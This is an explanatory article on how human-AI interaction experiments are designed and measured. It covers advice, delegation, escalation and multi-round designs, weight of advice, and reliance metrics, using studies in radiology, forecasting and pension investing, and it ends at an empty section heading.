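# How experiments on human-AI interaction are designed: advice, delegation, escalation and multi-round collaboration

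## What these experiments vary and what they compare

In human-AI interaction experiments, researchers give people a task and an AI system to do it with, control how the two work together, and score the outcome. Psychologists, computer scientists, economists and medical researchers run them on tasks such as diagnosing patients, assessing loans and spotting fake hotel reviews. The AI may be an image classifier that outputs a single probability, or a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) that can hold a conversation.

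Most of these experiments use one of four designs. In an advice design, the AI gives a recommendation and the person makes the final decision. In a delegation design, the person chooses whether the AI will do the task. In an escalation design, a case passes from the AI to a person when the AI, a monitoring rule or a supervisor triggers the handoff. In a multi-round collaboration design, the person and the AI exchange several messages or drafts before they settle on an outcome.

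### One X-ray in four designs

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a chest X-ray with a cloudy patch to explain why a radiologist and an AI together might judge whether a patient has pneumonia better than either would alone. The patch could be fluid, pus or blood, and the patient's history helps to tell which. Without a persistent cough, for example, cancer becomes more likely. The software in the study worked from the image alone, while radiologists normally have the history too.

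In an advice experiment, a radiologist can see an X-ray with the AI's estimate, say a 70% probability of pneumonia, before writing the report. Researchers can also have the radiologist commit to an answer before seeing the estimate. In *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet*, Gomez, Cho and colleagues (2024) call these two orders AI-first and AI-follow, and counted 67 instances of the first and 28 of the second in 131 interaction sequences from 105 articles. AI-follow lets researchers compare the radiologist's first answer with the final one. In both orders the radiologist holds the final decision right, meaning the power to determine the outcome that the researchers score, so the researchers learn how people use advice.

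In a delegation experiment, the radiologist decides whether to read each film in a queue or leave it to the AI, whose answer is then final. Gomez and colleagues note that in some experiments people hand over the decision without seeing the AI's answer and cannot correct it afterwards. Researchers use this set-up to find out when people give up control and whether they do so on the right cases.

In an escalation experiment, the software analyses the film first and issues a result if its estimate is close to 0% or 100%. If the estimate falls in between, the film goes to the radiologist. The difficulty is deciding when the AI should hand over, because a cautious threshold sends the radiologist nearly every film and a lax one lets errors through. Hospitals also use versions of this outside experiments. *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences* describes a pilot in a Singapore clinic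 in which films that the software classed as abnormal went to a radiologist for a same-day report. Doctors could act on the "normal" films straight away, or ask a radiologist for an early reading if they had doubts.

In multi-round collaboration, the radiologist describes the case to a chatbot, gets an opinion, objects that the patient has no cough, gets a revised opinion, and continues until satisfied. Researchers can study who raises which point, who defers to the other, and whether the last answer is better than the first. This design is harder to analyse than the others because no two radiologists will have the same conversation.

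| Design | Who answers first | Who holds the final decision right | What triggers a change of control | Rounds | What researchers want to learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | The AI, or the person and then the AI | The person | Nothing; the person keeps control | One, sometimes with a revised answer | How people use advice |
| Delegation | Whichever party the person picks | Whichever party the person picks | The person's choice | One choice per case | When people give up control |
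| Escalation | Usually the AI | The AI on cases it keeps, the person on cases it passes on | The AI's uncertainty, a monitoring rule or a supervisor | Usually one transfer | When the AI should hand over |
| Multi-round collaboration | Either | Usually the person | No fixed event; the lead can shift at any turn | Several | How joint work unfolds |

Researchers have studied some parts of this table much more than others. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after input from the AI.

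### Three conditions and two comparisons

Whether combining a human with an AI is worthwhile depends on how well each performs alone. A full experiment therefore needs to measure the human alone, the AI alone, and the two together on the same task.

Augmentation is the gain of the human and AI together over the human alone, and synergy is their gain over the better of the two. If the human scores H, the AI scores A and the combination scores C, augmentation is C − H and synergy is C − max(H, A). For example, if radiologists alone classify 60% of films correctly, the AI alone 80%, and radiologists working with the AI 70%, augmentation is 70 − 60 = +10 percentage points and synergy is 70 − 80 = −10 points, because the combination does better than the radiologists alone but worse than the AI alone. The two measures are equal when the human is at least as good as the AI.

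Human-AI combinations show synergy on some tasks and not on others. Vaccaro and colleagues cite one research team that ran the same experimental design, with the same interface and participant pool, on several tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people alone got 55% right, the AI alone 73% and the combination 69%, so augmentation was +14 points and synergy was −4. On bird photographs, people alone got 81%, the AI alone 73% and the combination 90%, so augmentation and synergy were both +9. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at judging when to overrule it. That is plausible, but the two tasks could differ in many other ways.

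Which comparison matters depends on the alternatives. If the law requires a doctor to sign every report, a hospital cannot use the AI alone, so augmentation is the useful measure. If the software could report some films by itself, the hospital also needs to know about synergy. Most studies lack the AI-alone result needed to calculate it. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, collected 1,955 comparisons between people with generative AI and people without it, and only 171 included a result for the AI alone. Without an AI-alone condition, a study of the imaginary radiologists above would report only a 10-point gain.

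For an image classifier, the missing AI-alone condition is easy to add, because researchers can run the software on the same images without recruiting anyone. In the radiology experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the 227 participating radiologists, yet showing them its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. Without the AI-alone result, a reader might conclude that the AI was inaccurate. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a condition was absent but reduced it when the AI was uncertain, and the average hid both effects.

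These comparisons require a way to score answers, which can be difficult in medicine because many chest conditions have no definitive test. Agarwal and colleagues asked five experienced chest radiologists for a probability on each of 324 patients, averaged the five, and counted a condition as present if the average was above 50%. Accuracy in their study therefore means agreement with that panel, though they tried several other standards and got similar results. Whether an experiment finds an effect can also depend on which outcome it measures. *Delegating or Doing?* (2026) studied people who could use a software interface themselves or hand operations to an assistant. It found no difference in task time between conditions but a clear difference in interaction effort, such as clicks and page changes.

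### Random assignment, between people and within them

If the most enthusiastic radiologists are the ones who use the AI, their results may reflect their enthusiasm or skill more than the effect of the software. Random assignment lets chance decide which people or cases get each condition. With enough people or cases, other differences between the conditions tend to even out.

Observational studies lack this protection, though they can be much larger and run longer than laboratory studies. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed more than 100,000 scans and nearly 400 radiologists while a hospital system introduced software that detects blood clots in the lungs. Radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings at first and 12% by the second year. But the number of scans also rose over that period, and the decline could reflect experience with the software,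 a different mix of patients, or work pressure.

Researchers who do randomise have to choose between comparing different people and comparing people with themselves. In a between-person experiment, each participant works in only one condition. *From Bench to Bedside* (2025) reports such a trial, which randomly divided six radiologists into a group with AI-drafted reports and a group without. One radiologist from each group reported on each patient, so both groups read the same films. But the groups contained different radiologists, and with only three in each, one unusually good reader could account for much of a difference between them.

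A within-person experiment puts every participant through every condition, which removes differences in skill from the comparison. It also needs fewer people, which matters when participants are as expensive to hire as radiologists. However, earlier readings can affect later ones. In *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, three radiologists read the same 50 X-rays twice, once with AI and once without. The researchers balanced the order so that the AI-assisted reading was equally likely to come first or second, but they set no minimum gap between the two readings, and a radiologist may well remember a striking X-ray from the first.

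Agarwal and colleagues dealt with this by running three versions of their experiment. Each version varied whether the radiologist saw the AI's prediction and whether they saw the patient's history, which gives four conditions.

- In one version, 159 radiologists each read 60 films, 15 per condition, with the conditions in random order. Nobody saw a film twice, so memory could not interfere, but the data cannot show how one radiologist's opinion of one film changes when the AI's prediction appears.
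- In another, 33 radiologists read every film in all four conditions, over four sessions at least two weeks apart.
- In the last, 35 radiologists read 50 films without the AI and then again with it. Here the AI could not contaminate the unaided reading, but any change might come from taking a second look.

The two-week gap seems to have prevented carryover between sessions. Radiologists moved toward the AI's prediction when it was on the screen, but not when they had seen it only in an earlier session. The estimated effects were also similar when the researchers used only each radiologist's first condition, a between-person comparison.

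Experiments can also randomise units other than people. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* reports a trial in five English hospital trusts that randomised whole days. On some days the AI set the priority of films for reporting, and on others it did not. Staff could see the AI's marks on the images on all days. The trial can therefore measure the effect of prioritisation but not the value of the marks, because no group worked without them.

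### Reliance and trust

Reliance is the observed degree to which a person's decision follows the AI. Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) similarly describes trust as a general impression of a system, and reliance as something seen case by case, when people accept or reject particular pieces of advice. In a delegation experiment, the natural measure of reliance is the share of cases that people hand over to the AI.

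Participants' answers to trust questionnaires are only loosely related to their behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.425 between participants' trust scores and their tendency to follow the AI's recommendation, so the scores accounted for roughly 18% of the variation in behaviour (0.425² ≈ 0.18).

People's ratings of an assistant can differ widely from how often they follow its advice. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students answered two-option questions about science, logic and probability and then discussed five of them with a chatbot. For one group, the chatbot argued for the wrong answer in each of the first four conversations, and the students saw the correct answer after every one. They rated this assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability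 but still followed its advice on 61% of final trials. A researcher with only the ratings would have expected them to ignore it. Some of this reliance may have been reasonable, because the final question was always one on which the student had little confidence, and many may have had nothing better to go on.

Agarwal and colleagues estimated that the radiologists they studied instead gave the AI's predictions too little weight relative to their own judgement, although only 16% of the radiologists described the AI as inaccurate in a closing survey.

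### Studies that mix the designs

The four designs can overlap in a single experiment. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial in which 70 doctors worked through written patient cases with a customised version of GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. The trial used the AI-first and AI-follow contrast from advice experiments: one group could use the AI from the start, and the other answered first and consulted it afterwards. It also involved multi-round collaboration, because both groups could then discuss the case freely with the AI before submitting a final answer.

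Doctors scored 75% with conventional resources, 85% when they had the AI first, and 82% when they had it second. The AI alone scored 87% according to the results section and 90% according to the abstract. Augmentation was therefore about 10 points with the AI first and 7 with it second. Synergy was negative because both groups with the AI scored below either figure for the AI alone, though the differences were not statistically significant.

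The mixture makes these numbers harder to interpret. The 75% comes from the first answers of the doctors who consulted the AI second, so those doctors are compared with themselves, and part of the 7-point difference might come from a chance to reconsider. The AI-first group is compared with different people. It is also unclear what the conversation added, because 14 of the 43 doctors in the AI-second group and 3 of the 27 in the AI-first group never went beyond the required input.

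Other studies combine advice with escalation. In *AI-based software for lung nodule detection in chest X-rays* (2022), radiologists labelled the films first, and software then flagged some of them for a second reading. In one version the flags counted without review, while in the other a remote radiologist reviewed each flagged film and could reject the flag. The two versions therefore differ in who had the authority to make the final decision.

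Agarwal and colleagues used the results of their advice experiment to calculate how a hospital should delegate films. Given the cost of a radiologist's time and of a missed diagnosis, they worked out which films should go to the AI, to a radiologist, or to a radiologist with the AI's prediction. The calculation assigned most films to the AI alone or a radiologist alone, and few to the two together. No radiologist worked under this arrangement. Radiologists who know that the AI has already handled the easy films may read the remaining ones differently, and the researchers acknowledge that their calculation leaves out changed expectations about difficulty.

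## Advice experiments that measure how far a numerical estimate moves

When the answer to a task is a number, a person can follow advice part of the way, and researchers can measure how far. Psychologists first developed an experiment for this with human advisors. They call it the judge-advisor design because one person (the judge) makes the decision and the other (the advisor) only offers an opinion. *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (Sniezek and Buckley, 1995) was among the early papers to use the name.

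### The judge-advisor design

Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, ran a simple version with 30 undergraduates. It had four steps:

1. **First estimate.** The students guessed the dates of 15 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal.
2. **Advice.** The computer then showed each question again, with the student's own guess and a guess from an adviser identified only by a letter. It drew the advice at random from 50 guesses that other students had made earlier.
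3. **Final estimate.** The students answered again. They could ignore the advice, adopt it or settle somewhere in between.
4. **Payment for accuracy.** They earned one shekel, then about $0.30, for each final estimate with a smaller error than average.

The bonus gave students a reason to use the advice as well as they could. They never saw the correct answers, so they could not learn during the session whether the advice was good. The advice came from similar students, so it was about as accurate as their own guesses, with an average error of 50 years compared with 56 for their own. A student with no special knowledge of an event therefore had little reason to prefer their own guess to the advice, or the advice to their own guess.

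In Yaniv's sample question, the student estimated that the canal opened in 1905, and the adviser estimated 1830. It opened in 1869, so averaging the two estimates would have given an answer less than two years off. Averaging works this well only when the two errors fall on opposite sides of the truth, but according to *Seeking advice* it is usually the most successful strategy.

### Weight of advice

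The weight of advice is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a person first estimates 100, receives advice of 160 and revises their estimate to 118. They have moved 18 of the 60 units towards the advice, so the weight of advice is 0.3. If the true value is 150, their error has fallen from 50 to 32. Averaging their first estimate with the advice would have given 130 and cut the error to 20, and copying the advice would have cut it to 10.

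The best weight to give advice depends on how accurate the advice is compared with the person's first estimate. If neither estimate is biased and their errors are independent, the weight that minimises the expected squared error is V₁ / (V₁ + V₂), where V₁ is the variance of the person's own errors and V₂ the variance of the adviser's. If the two estimates are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5. A weight of 0.3 is best only if the adviser's errors have about 2.3 times the variance of the person's own (0.7 / 0.3). Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, use this relationship to infer from a person's weights how precise they think the advice is. The inference holds only if people combine estimates this way.

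The students in Yaniv's experiment gave the advice an average weight of 0.27, and 28 of the 30 averaged below 0.5. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, call this common result egocentric discounting. Yaniv's explanation is that people know the reasons behind their own estimate but not the adviser's. If so, people who know more should discount advice more, since they have more reasons for their own estimates. The more accurate half of the students did give the advice less weight than the other half, 0.20 against 0.33.

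The students got most of the benefit of a second opinion even though they discounted it. Their average error fell from 56.2 years to 44.8. Yaniv calculated the effect of giving the advice 0.17 more weight every time, which would have raised their average weight to the best achievable level. The error would have fallen only slightly further, from 38.9 to 37.8 years in the better-informed half and from 50.7 to 48.1 in the other.

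People take advice partly for reasons other than its accuracy. Harvey and Fischer (1997), in *Taking Advice*, gave people different amounts of training in a judgement task and then offered them advice. Even experienced judges took some advice from novices, apparently because they were reluctant to reject help completely. They also took about twice as much advice on the most important judgements, which the researchers interpret as sharing responsibility. Either motive could be weaker when the adviser is software, so a weight measured with human advisers may not apply to equally good advice from AI.

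The weight people give advice also depends on how far it is from their own estimate. In a second experiment, Yaniv chose advice that was near each student's first estimate, at an intermediate distance or far from it. Among better-informed students, the weight fell from 0.33 for near advice to 0.17 for far advice, while less-informed students showed no clear pattern (0.44, 0.53 and 0.49). In a third experiment, a computer generated advice that was a fixed number of years above or below the student's estimate. This gave Yaniv exact control over distance, but half the advice pointed away from the truth, and the students' average error barely changed (65.6 years before, 63.4 after). Researchers who invent the advice can therefore measure how far people move, but not how much they would gain from a real adviser.

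### Where the measure fails

If the advice equals the first estimate, the formula divides by zero. A small gap between the two can also make the weight misleadingly large. A person who first says 100, receives the advice 102 and ends at 110 has a weight of 5, though the advice may have had nothing to do with the change. Liu and Sinchaisri dropped cases in which the gap was under five units. Dropping them can lose useful information, because advice that agrees with a person may make them more confident without changing their estimate.

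People can also move away from the advice or past it. With a first estimate of 100 and advice of 160, a final estimate of 88 gives a weight of −0.2 and one of 172 gives 1.2. Some researchers round these weights to 0 and 1, which gives a person who moved away from the advice the same weight as one who ignored it. This mattered little in Yaniv's first experiment, where over 95% of final estimates lay between the first estimate and the advice.

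A bigger problem is that an average weight can hide very different responses to advice. Yaniv's students moved about a quarter of the way on average, with a mean weight of 0.27, but only 58% of the individual weights were between 0 and 0.3. Another 20% were around a half, and 22% were 0.7 or higher, meaning that the students mostly or entirely adopted the advice. Groups with the same average weight can also differ in accuracy. In the earlier example, the first estimate was 100, the advice was 160 and the true value was 150. If one person ignores the advice and another copies it, their average weight is 0.5 and their average error is 30. If both go halfway, their average weight is still 0.5, but their average error is 20.

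The method of averaging can even change which adviser appears more influential. Liu and Sinchaisri had 69 participants in a university course play a forecasting game in the role of city managers. In one task, for example, they forecast the number of applications to a grant programme. The advice carried a label saying that it came from the city's own AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert, although the researchers had fixed all the numbers in advance. They summarised the same rounds in two ways:

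| Label on the advice | One weight fitted to all rounds | Weight of advice averaged across participants |
|---|---|---|
| City's AI system | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| Personal AI assistant | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Human expert | 0.55 | 0.44 |

The city's AI ranks first by one method and last by the other, but the differences between labels could easily be chance in both columns. The fitted weight minimises squared errors, so a round in which the advice was ten times further from the first forecast counts a hundred times as much. The fitted weights are higher, which suggests that these participants, unlike Yaniv's better-informed students, moved a larger share of the way towards the advice when it was far from their first forecast. Perhaps the largest gaps occurred when the first forecast was a wild guess that people readily gave up.

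Asking for a first estimate might change how people respond to the advice, because a person who has committed to a number may feel obliged to defend it. Researchers need that estimate to calculate how much weight the person gives the advice, so they cannot show the advice first.

Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, tested whether having an opinion of one's own makes people worse at using the opinions of others. Their 67 students estimated the calories in 20 foods. One group saw the name of each food, gave an estimate and then saw five other people's. The other group saw a code letter instead of the name, along with six other people's estimates, so they had no basis for an opinion of their own. The second group had a smaller average error, 66.0 calories against 76.2. Students who knew the food stuck to their first estimate 52.5% of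 the time. Although they had six opinions available, counting their own, their final estimates were only about as accurate as the average of two opinions picked at random.

In a follow-up experiment nobody gave a first estimate, and the students who knew the name of the food still did worse, by almost the same margin (76.0 against 66.1). They seem to do worse because they can form an opinion, whether or not they have to state it. This is reassuring for the judge-advisor design, but it covers only accuracy on one kind of question. The follow-up also could not show whether stating an estimate changes how much weight people give to advice, because that weight cannot be calculated without a first estimate.

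### From human advisers to AI

Replacing the human adviser with an AI requires little change to the experiment, since participants already saw the advice only as a number with a label. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026; DGP stands for data-generating process), participants looked at 160 photographs and estimated the probability that the person in each was over 21. The researchers estimated how much weight each participant gave to an AI's recommendations. Participants who were ten points more confident in their own judgement, on a 100-point scale, gave the AI about 0.03 less weight. Those who believed the AI was ten percentage points more accurate gave it about 0.03 more.

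This resembles Yaniv's finding about better-informed students, but confidence is a poor measure of knowledge. In the calorie experiment, students who could not see the names of the foods were less confident than the others but more accurate.

Earlier researchers had asked whether people treat advice differently because it comes from a machine, and their answers seemed to conflict. In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes avoided it, even when it was more accurate than a human. They called this *algorithm aversion*. In 2019 Logg, Minson and Moore reported *algorithm appreciation*, in which people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person.

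The experiments differed in what participants knew and what they had to decide. Rebholz, Uphoff and colleagues (2025) note in *Individualized Algorithmic Advice as a Strategic Signal on Competitive Markets* that aversion appears especially when people have seen the advisers' errors, while appreciation appeared when they had no information about performance. Participants in the 2015 experiments chose whether the algorithm's forecasts or a human's would determine their bonus, whereas Logg and her colleagues used the judge-advisor design and compared weights of advice. Someone might willingly move 40% of the way towards an algorithm's estimate and still refuse to let it make the whole decision. Consistent with this, Dietvorst and his colleagues found in 2018 that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its output even slightly.

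The two results are therefore compatible, and neither is a general rule about how people respond to AI. Seeing an AI make errors does not always lead people to avoid it, as Jones and colleagues found with their unreliable chatbot. People also discount human advice, so a low weight on AI advice is not by itself a sign of aversion. To detect aversion, researchers need to give the same advice under a human label and an AI label. The city manager game had both labels, but each came with different forecasting tasks in a fixed order, so it cannot isolate the effect of the label.

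### Advice on a pension portfolio

Unlike a date or a calorie count, the right way to invest a pension depends partly on how much risk a person wants. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension among eleven investment products. Participants saw each product's past returns and risk, chose a portfolio, saw an AI's recommended portfolio next to their own, and chose again. Their bonus depended on how their portfolio did in a simulation.

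The recommendations came from two OpenAI models that were current when the experiment took place in spring 2024. Both models were given the same table of products. GPT-4 Turbo produced an aggressive portfolio, with 30% in one of the riskiest products, while GPT-4o produced a more cautious one spread over ten products. Each participant received one of the two recommendations at random, with or without a short explanation. Participants knew that the advice came from an AI but not which one.

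A portfolio contains several numbers, so the researchers extended the weight of advice to handle them together. Let g be the list of changes that would turn the first portfolio into the recommended one, and d the list of changes the person made. The weight is the sum of the products of matching entries in d and g, divided by the sum of the squares of the entries in g. Suppose a person splits their money 60/40/0 among three products, the AI recommends 20/40/40, and the person ends at 40/30/30. Then g is (−40, 0, +40), d is (−20, −10, +30), and the weight is (800 + 0 + 1,200) / 3,200, or about 0.63. The cut to the second product adds nothing to the weight because the AI recommended no change to that product.

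After seeing the advice, 81% of participants changed their portfolio, and 95% of those moved towards the recommendation. The average weight of advice was 0.51 among participants who changed their portfolio, and 0.41 among all participants, counting those who changed nothing as zero. Reporting only the 0.51 would overstate the influence of the advice.

Neither average proves that the advice caused the changes, because some people might have adjusted their portfolio on a second look anyway. Comparing the two randomly assigned groups solves this problem. The researchers placed every portfolio on a scale from the cautious recommendation at 0 to the aggressive one at 1. After adjustment for participants' first portfolios, the groups ended 0.37 apart on average (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.43), so about 37% of the difference between the recommendations carried through to what people chose.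 Participants' changes also tracked the recommendation they had received and were unrelated to the other one.

People who received the aggressive advice ended up with expected returns 1.2 percentage points higher and volatility 2.1 points higher than those who received the cautious advice. The model a person got therefore changed how much risk they took, but it had no detectable effect on their portfolio's return relative to risk. The explanations made no clear difference.

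Overconfidence may account for some of the resistance. After the task, 27% of participants said that their first portfolio had both a higher expected return and a lower risk than the AI's, but this was true of only 3%. Those who made this mistake moved about 14% of the way to the recommendation, compared with 26% for everyone else. Since the question came after the decision, some of them may have been justifying their choice.

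Both models are long out of date, but this matters less than it would in a study of advice quality, because participants saw only fixed numbers and at most a paragraph of text. Still, people's expectations of AI may have changed since 2024, and a current assistant could ask about a person's circumstances and answer their objections.

### Advice from several AIs at once

People can now put the same question to several AI systems. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) studied 348 people from a crowdsourcing platform. Each judged 50 cases of a single kind, predicting whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone would want to see a speed-dating partner again. In the main experiment, 260 of them received advice from one, three or five AIs. Each AI was a decision tree, which classifies cases by a series of rules,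 and was right on exactly 70% of the cases. GPT-4o wrote readable explanations of how each tree reached its predictions.

Participants gave a first answer, saw the advice and answered again, as in Yaniv's experiment. Their answers were yes or no and could not move part of the way toward the advice, so the researchers counted how often participants who had first disagreed with the AIs' majority answer switched to it.

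Before any advice, participants were right 64% of the time. Three AIs helped more than one on two of the three tasks. On the income task, average accuracy was 73.7% with three AIs and 70.6% with one. On the dating task, median accuracy was 68% with three and 64% with one. On the reoffending task, the number of AIs made no significant difference to accuracy. Five AIs were not significantly better than one on any task. Participants with three AIs on the income task were more accurate than any single AI. The fair comparison, however, would be with the panel's majority vote, which can be more accurate than each of its members.

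Agreement among the AIs had a larger effect on switching than their number. With a panel of three AIs on the income task, participants switched to the majority answer 84% of the time when all three agreed and 44% when one disagreed. Unanimity also made participants more likely to give up a correct answer when the panel was wrong. With five AIs, advice that split three to two did not improve accuracy on any task.

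Tsuchiya and Baba randomised the number of AIs but not whether they agreed, which depended on the case. Unanimous panels were also right more often, so following them was often sensible. But the AIs were all trained on the same 500 cases, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than agreement among independent advisers. Participants may not have taken that into account. In a second experiment, Tsuchiya and Baba gave three AIs names, faces and a conversational tone, and found no difference in accuracy or switching.

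The city manager game included a numerical version of this situation, where participants saw forecasts from both the city's AI and a personal AI assistant. The fitted weights were 0.35 on the participant's own first forecast, 0.37 on the city's AI and 0.28 on the assistant. The weight on the participant's own forecast was also 0.35 when the city's AI was the only adviser. Adding the assistant therefore seems to have reduced the weight participants gave the city's AI, but not the weight they gave their own forecasts.

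Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel cite a similar result for human advisers, whose opinions received about the same total weight whether there were two, four or eight of them. If people treat AIs the same way, adding AI advisers will mostly divide a fixed share of influence among more of them, which might help explain why five were no better than three. The evidence from the game is thin, however. It had only two rounds for each combination of advisers, and participants kept a weight of 0.45 on their own forecast when the personal assistant was the only adviser.

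## Advice experiments that separate good advice from bad

When a task has a fixed set of answers, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", researchers can measure whether people follow the AI when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. The weight of advice does not apply to these tasks.

To separate good advice from bad, researchers pick cases whose correct answers they know and control how often the AI is wrong. Some use a real model and choose cases so that it errs at the rate they want. Others write the recommendations themselves. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reviews 22 such studies, 15 with a real AI and 7 with a simulated one.

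### Four kinds of case

Suppose a person answers 100 yes/no questions, then sees an AI's answer to each and can change their mind. Their first answers and the AI's might compare like this:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right at first | 48 | 12 |
| Person wrong at first | 32 | 8 |

The person alone scores 60 and the AI alone scores 80. They disagree on 44 questions, of which the person gets 12 right and the AI gets 32 right. If people keep their answer whenever the AI agrees with it, advice can improve the score only on these 44 questions. Suppose the person follows the AI in half of each kind of disagreement. They then keep 6 of their 12 right answers and gain 16 of the AI's 32. With the 48 questions that both got right, the pair scores 48 + 6 + 16 = 70, which is better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone.

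The 6 right answers that the person gave up are overreliance, and the 16 right recommendations that they rejected are underreliance. Researchers often report two conditional rates, which Schemmer and colleagues defined in 2023 and which *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces:

- **Relative AI reliance** is the share of cases in which the person switches to the AI's answer when only the AI is right. Here it is 16/32, or 50%.
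- **Relative self-reliance** is the share of cases in which the person keeps their own answer when only they are right. Here it is 6/12, also 50%.

If a is the first rate and s the second, the pair scores 48 + 32a + 12s. Someone who always follows the AI has a = 1 and s = 0, and scores 80. A person who adopts 90% of the AI's right answers needs to keep only about 27% of their own right answers to match that score. A person who adopts fewer than 62.5% of the AI's right answers cannot match it, even by keeping all of their own.

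Simpler measures don't show these differences. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses an agreement fraction, the share of final answers that match the AI's, and a switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements in which the person adopts the AI's answer. In the example, the agreement fraction is 78%, which includes 56 questions on which the two agreed from the start. The switch fraction is 50%, because the person switched on 22 of the 44 disagreements. The pair would score 82 if all 22 switches were corrections, but 58 if 12 of them replaced right answers with wrong ones.

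### What each order of advice can measure

Both conditional rates depend on the person's answer before the advice, so researchers need the AI-follow order to calculate them. In an AI-first experiment, a participant who agrees with the AI may have followed it or reached the same conclusion anyway.

Researchers who show the AI's advice first can still measure its average effect if they randomly assign another group to work without it. In the example, of the 20 questions that the AI gets wrong, people would answer 12 correctly without it and only 6 with it. Of the 80 questions that the AI gets right, they would answer 48 correctly without it and 64 with it. The comparison measures the net harm and the net benefit, but not how many people changed their minds in each direction.

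What a study measures seems to influence its design. AI-first designs, which show the advice at once, were more common in Gomez and colleagues' broad sample of experiments. But of the 22 studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, all of which measured whether people relied on the AI appropriately, 20 had participants answer first and only 4 showed the advice at once (some did both).

Asking for a first answer also lets researchers measure confidence before and after the advice. Tsuchiya and Baba did this with a seven-point scale, which can detect an effect even when the answer stays the same. They also had participants pick out the features that the AI had highlighted, to check that they had read the explanation. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analyzed 206 disagreements between the AI and 27 participants. People were less likely to adopt the AI's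 answer when they had been more confident in their own (odds ratio 0.58), even after controlling for whether each answer was correct.

The drawback, as with numerical estimates, is that people may defend an answer they have already given. *First Impressions* (2026) tested AI summaries of user reviews and found that they influenced readers most when shown before the reviews. Summaries shown afterwards often did not change readers' opinions. An AI-follow experiment could therefore underestimate the influence of software that shows its answer from the start.

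### Judging reliance against the best use of the information

A more basic problem with the conditional rates is that they can count a person's best available strategy as overreliance. In the 100-question example, the AI is right in 32 of the 44 disagreements. Someone who can't tell when the AI is right does best by following it every time, which gives a score of 80. They would also give up their own right answers in the other 12 disagreements, so their overreliance rate would be 100%.

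Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that researchers should instead compare people with a rational decision-maker who has the same information. They define reliance as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when the two disagree. They then distinguish performance losses caused by following the AI too often or too rarely from those caused by following it on the wrong cases.

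Suppose the AI also reports whether its confidence is high or low. It reports high confidence in 33 of the disagreements and is right in 30 of them. It reports low confidence in the other 11 and is right in 2.

| Strategy | Disagreements in which the person follows the AI | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Always follow the AI | 44 | 80 |
| Follow it whenever its confidence is high | 33 | 87 |
| Follow it in 22 of the high-confidence cases | 22 | 78 |
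| Follow it in half of each kind of disagreement | 22 | 70 |

The best possible score with this information is 87. The person in the example scores 70, which is 17 points lower. They follow the AI in 22 disagreements when they should follow it in 33. Even the best choice of 22 would score only 78, so they lose 9 points by following the AI too rarely, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. They lose the other 8 points, called discrimination loss, because they didn't choose the best 22 disagreements in which to follow the AI. To compare experiments, Guo and colleagues divide both losses by 7, the difference between the best possible score and the higher of the scores that the person and the AI get alone.

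They applied this method to data from earlier experiments. In Lai and Tan's 2019 study of fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even a perfect combination of their judgments and the AI's would barely have beaten the AI alone. The study therefore had little chance of finding synergy.

Bansal and colleagues had avoided this in 2021 by using an AI about as accurate as their participants, who answered questions from a law school admission test. Explanations did not improve the results, and the researchers suspected that the explanations made people rely too much on the AI. Guo and colleagues found that participants did follow the AI too often, but that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. If that is correct, telling people to trust the AI less would not have helped much.

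The best possible score is hard to estimate when every case is unique, as with written reviews. If researchers calculate it directly from the observed results, their ideal decision-maker effectively knows the answers, which makes real people look worse. Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis after grouping similar cases, a more cautious method, and reached the same conclusions.

People may also misjudge how much new information the AI provides. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) presents a theoretical model of a doctor and an AI that draw on some of the same evidence, such as a test result. If the doctor treats the AI's opinion as independent confirmation, they count that evidence twice. In the model, a weak AI can then make the doctor's decisions worse even though its advice contains useful information.

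### What participants need to know

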